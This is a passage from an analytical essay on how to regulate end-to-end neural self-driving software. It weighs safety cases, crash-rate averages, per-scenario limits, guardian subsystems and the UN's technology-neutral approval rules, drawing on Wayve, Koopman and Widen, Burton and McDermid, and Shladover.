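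The template divides development into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating cars on the road. Each stage has a worksheet with sections on the people, tools, materials, methods and working environment, and on how the company measured the quality of each. The template has at least 150 sections in total, and the study fills in three of the 15 worksheets.

| Worksheet | Evidence it lists |
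|---|---|
| Materials for setting requirements | Written requirements, change logs, a score for the quality of the training data |
| People who test the system | CVs, checked against the qualifications for each role |
| Methods used after release | Documented procedures for monitoring, incident analysis and updates, with audit reports |

The worksheets list kinds of evidence but give no results, such as failure rates or test scores. They also have no defeaters and no entry for an independent check on the network's path. The three don't include the worksheet for testing tools, which would presumably cover simulators. Qualified testers and audited procedures make test results more believable, but a company could have both and still build a network that fails once in 1,000 hours.

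Chen and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of their template, so Wayve may well have much more evidence than it has published. They acknowledge that their qualitative measures aren't enough for complex evidence, and that a company can't rely on standards alone because end-to-end AI lacks validated ones. The study shows how to organise a safety case for an end-to-end network, but it isn't evidence that the network is safe enough.

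Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, doesn't rely on fleet statistics alone either. He told Sequoia Capital in an interview that more data would not be enough. He said the architecture should also be "functionally safe", the term ISO 26262 uses for protection against malfunctions, and allow a robust safety case for the car's behaviour, which is closer to the subject of ISO 21448. He also thinks it naive to expect engineers to trace an intelligent machine's decision to a single line of code.

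Kendall agrees with Mobileye that architecture matters and that a company has to argue for safety as well as count failures. They still disagree about whether the safety measures can be part of the learned system. If the "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram can overrule the driving path, Wayve already has a kind of guardian, and it disagrees with Mobileye mainly about how much of the guardian engineers should write by hand. Waymo's learned validation layer raises the same question.

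### Why a better average may not be enough

Many safety engineers think that a low crash rate is necessary but not enough to prove the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen give two deliberately extreme examples. In one, self-driving cars halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the other, they cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Few people would accept either result, because the deaths follow a pattern that the maker could probably have corrected.

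A good average can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another, for example from people in cars to pedestrians. Courts don't excuse a driver for causing one death because the driver has prevented others. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they want the same standard applied to a computer that runs a red light.

American regulators already act on patterns of unsafe driving. Waymo recalled its software because its cars passed stopped school buses, despite its low crash rate, and Tesla recalled its software because it let cars roll through stop signs.

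Burton and McDermid reach a similar conclusion for technical reasons. They argue that accident rates become less relevant as systems become more complex, because the rates are hard to demonstrate, vary widely between situations and change with the software and the roads. They want separate limits for different scenarios, standardised across the industry.

Setting a separate limit for each kind of situation would require far more evidence than setting one overall limit. Suppose a regulator divided a target of one failure in 10 million hours equally among 100 kinds of situation. Each kind could then cause only one failure in a billion hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate on the road. If a car met a stopped school bus once every 200 hours, those hours would include 15 million such encounters. A company would have to simulate most of them or argue from the car's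 design that it is safe.

These objections are reasons not to rely on averages, but they don't show that a car needs a guardian. Tesla corrected the rolling stops by changing its training data, and Waymo's cars drove past the school buses despite having a guardian on board.

Steven Shladover, a retired researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that driving software can't depend entirely on machine learning and needs "explicit algorithmic safety guardrails". His main reason is that human drivers are hard to match on safety. In the United States, a fatal crash happens about once in 3.6 million hours of driving and an injury crash about once in 61,000 hours, and complex software rarely runs that long without failing.

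That is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't show that only guardrails can provide it. His examples also don't support the conclusion well. He criticises Tesla for not checking properly whether drivers were watching the road, and Cruise for its safety culture and incomplete crash reporting. His proposed rules cover limits on where cars may drive, reporting, audits and safety cases reviewed before deployment, but don't require guardrails.

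### Leaving the design to the maker

The case for regulating outcomes is that a rule about design can prevent companies from building something better. Siddartha Khastgir, a Warwick professor and a co-author of the Wayve study, welcomed the UN regulation as "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Experience with guardians so far partly supports him. A law requiring a guardian with simple distance rules and the power to brake would not have prevented the 2022 Cruise crash, and such rules missed most of the dangerous moments in the tests with Baidu's driving system.

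Koopman and Widen reject the complaint that standards stifle innovation, since the standards they recommend don't dictate the technology. A regulator could likewise require the maker to explain what happens when the network proposes an unsafe path without any sign of failure, without mandating a guardian. The maker could then either add a guardian or provide evidence that such paths are rare enough.

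The weakness of regulating outcomes is that nobody can measure the most important ones before release. Burton and McDermid describe a British government advisory body's proposal to address this by dividing the work between two regulators. One would review the safety case before release, and the other would monitor accidents afterwards and step in if the rate exceeded the target, although by then people would already have been hurt.

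Without a pass mark, much depends on who reviews the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to countries that receive another country's approval. The British representative replied that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. Since these countries recognise one another's approvals, the maker of an end-to-end network without a guardian would in principle have to convince only one of them.
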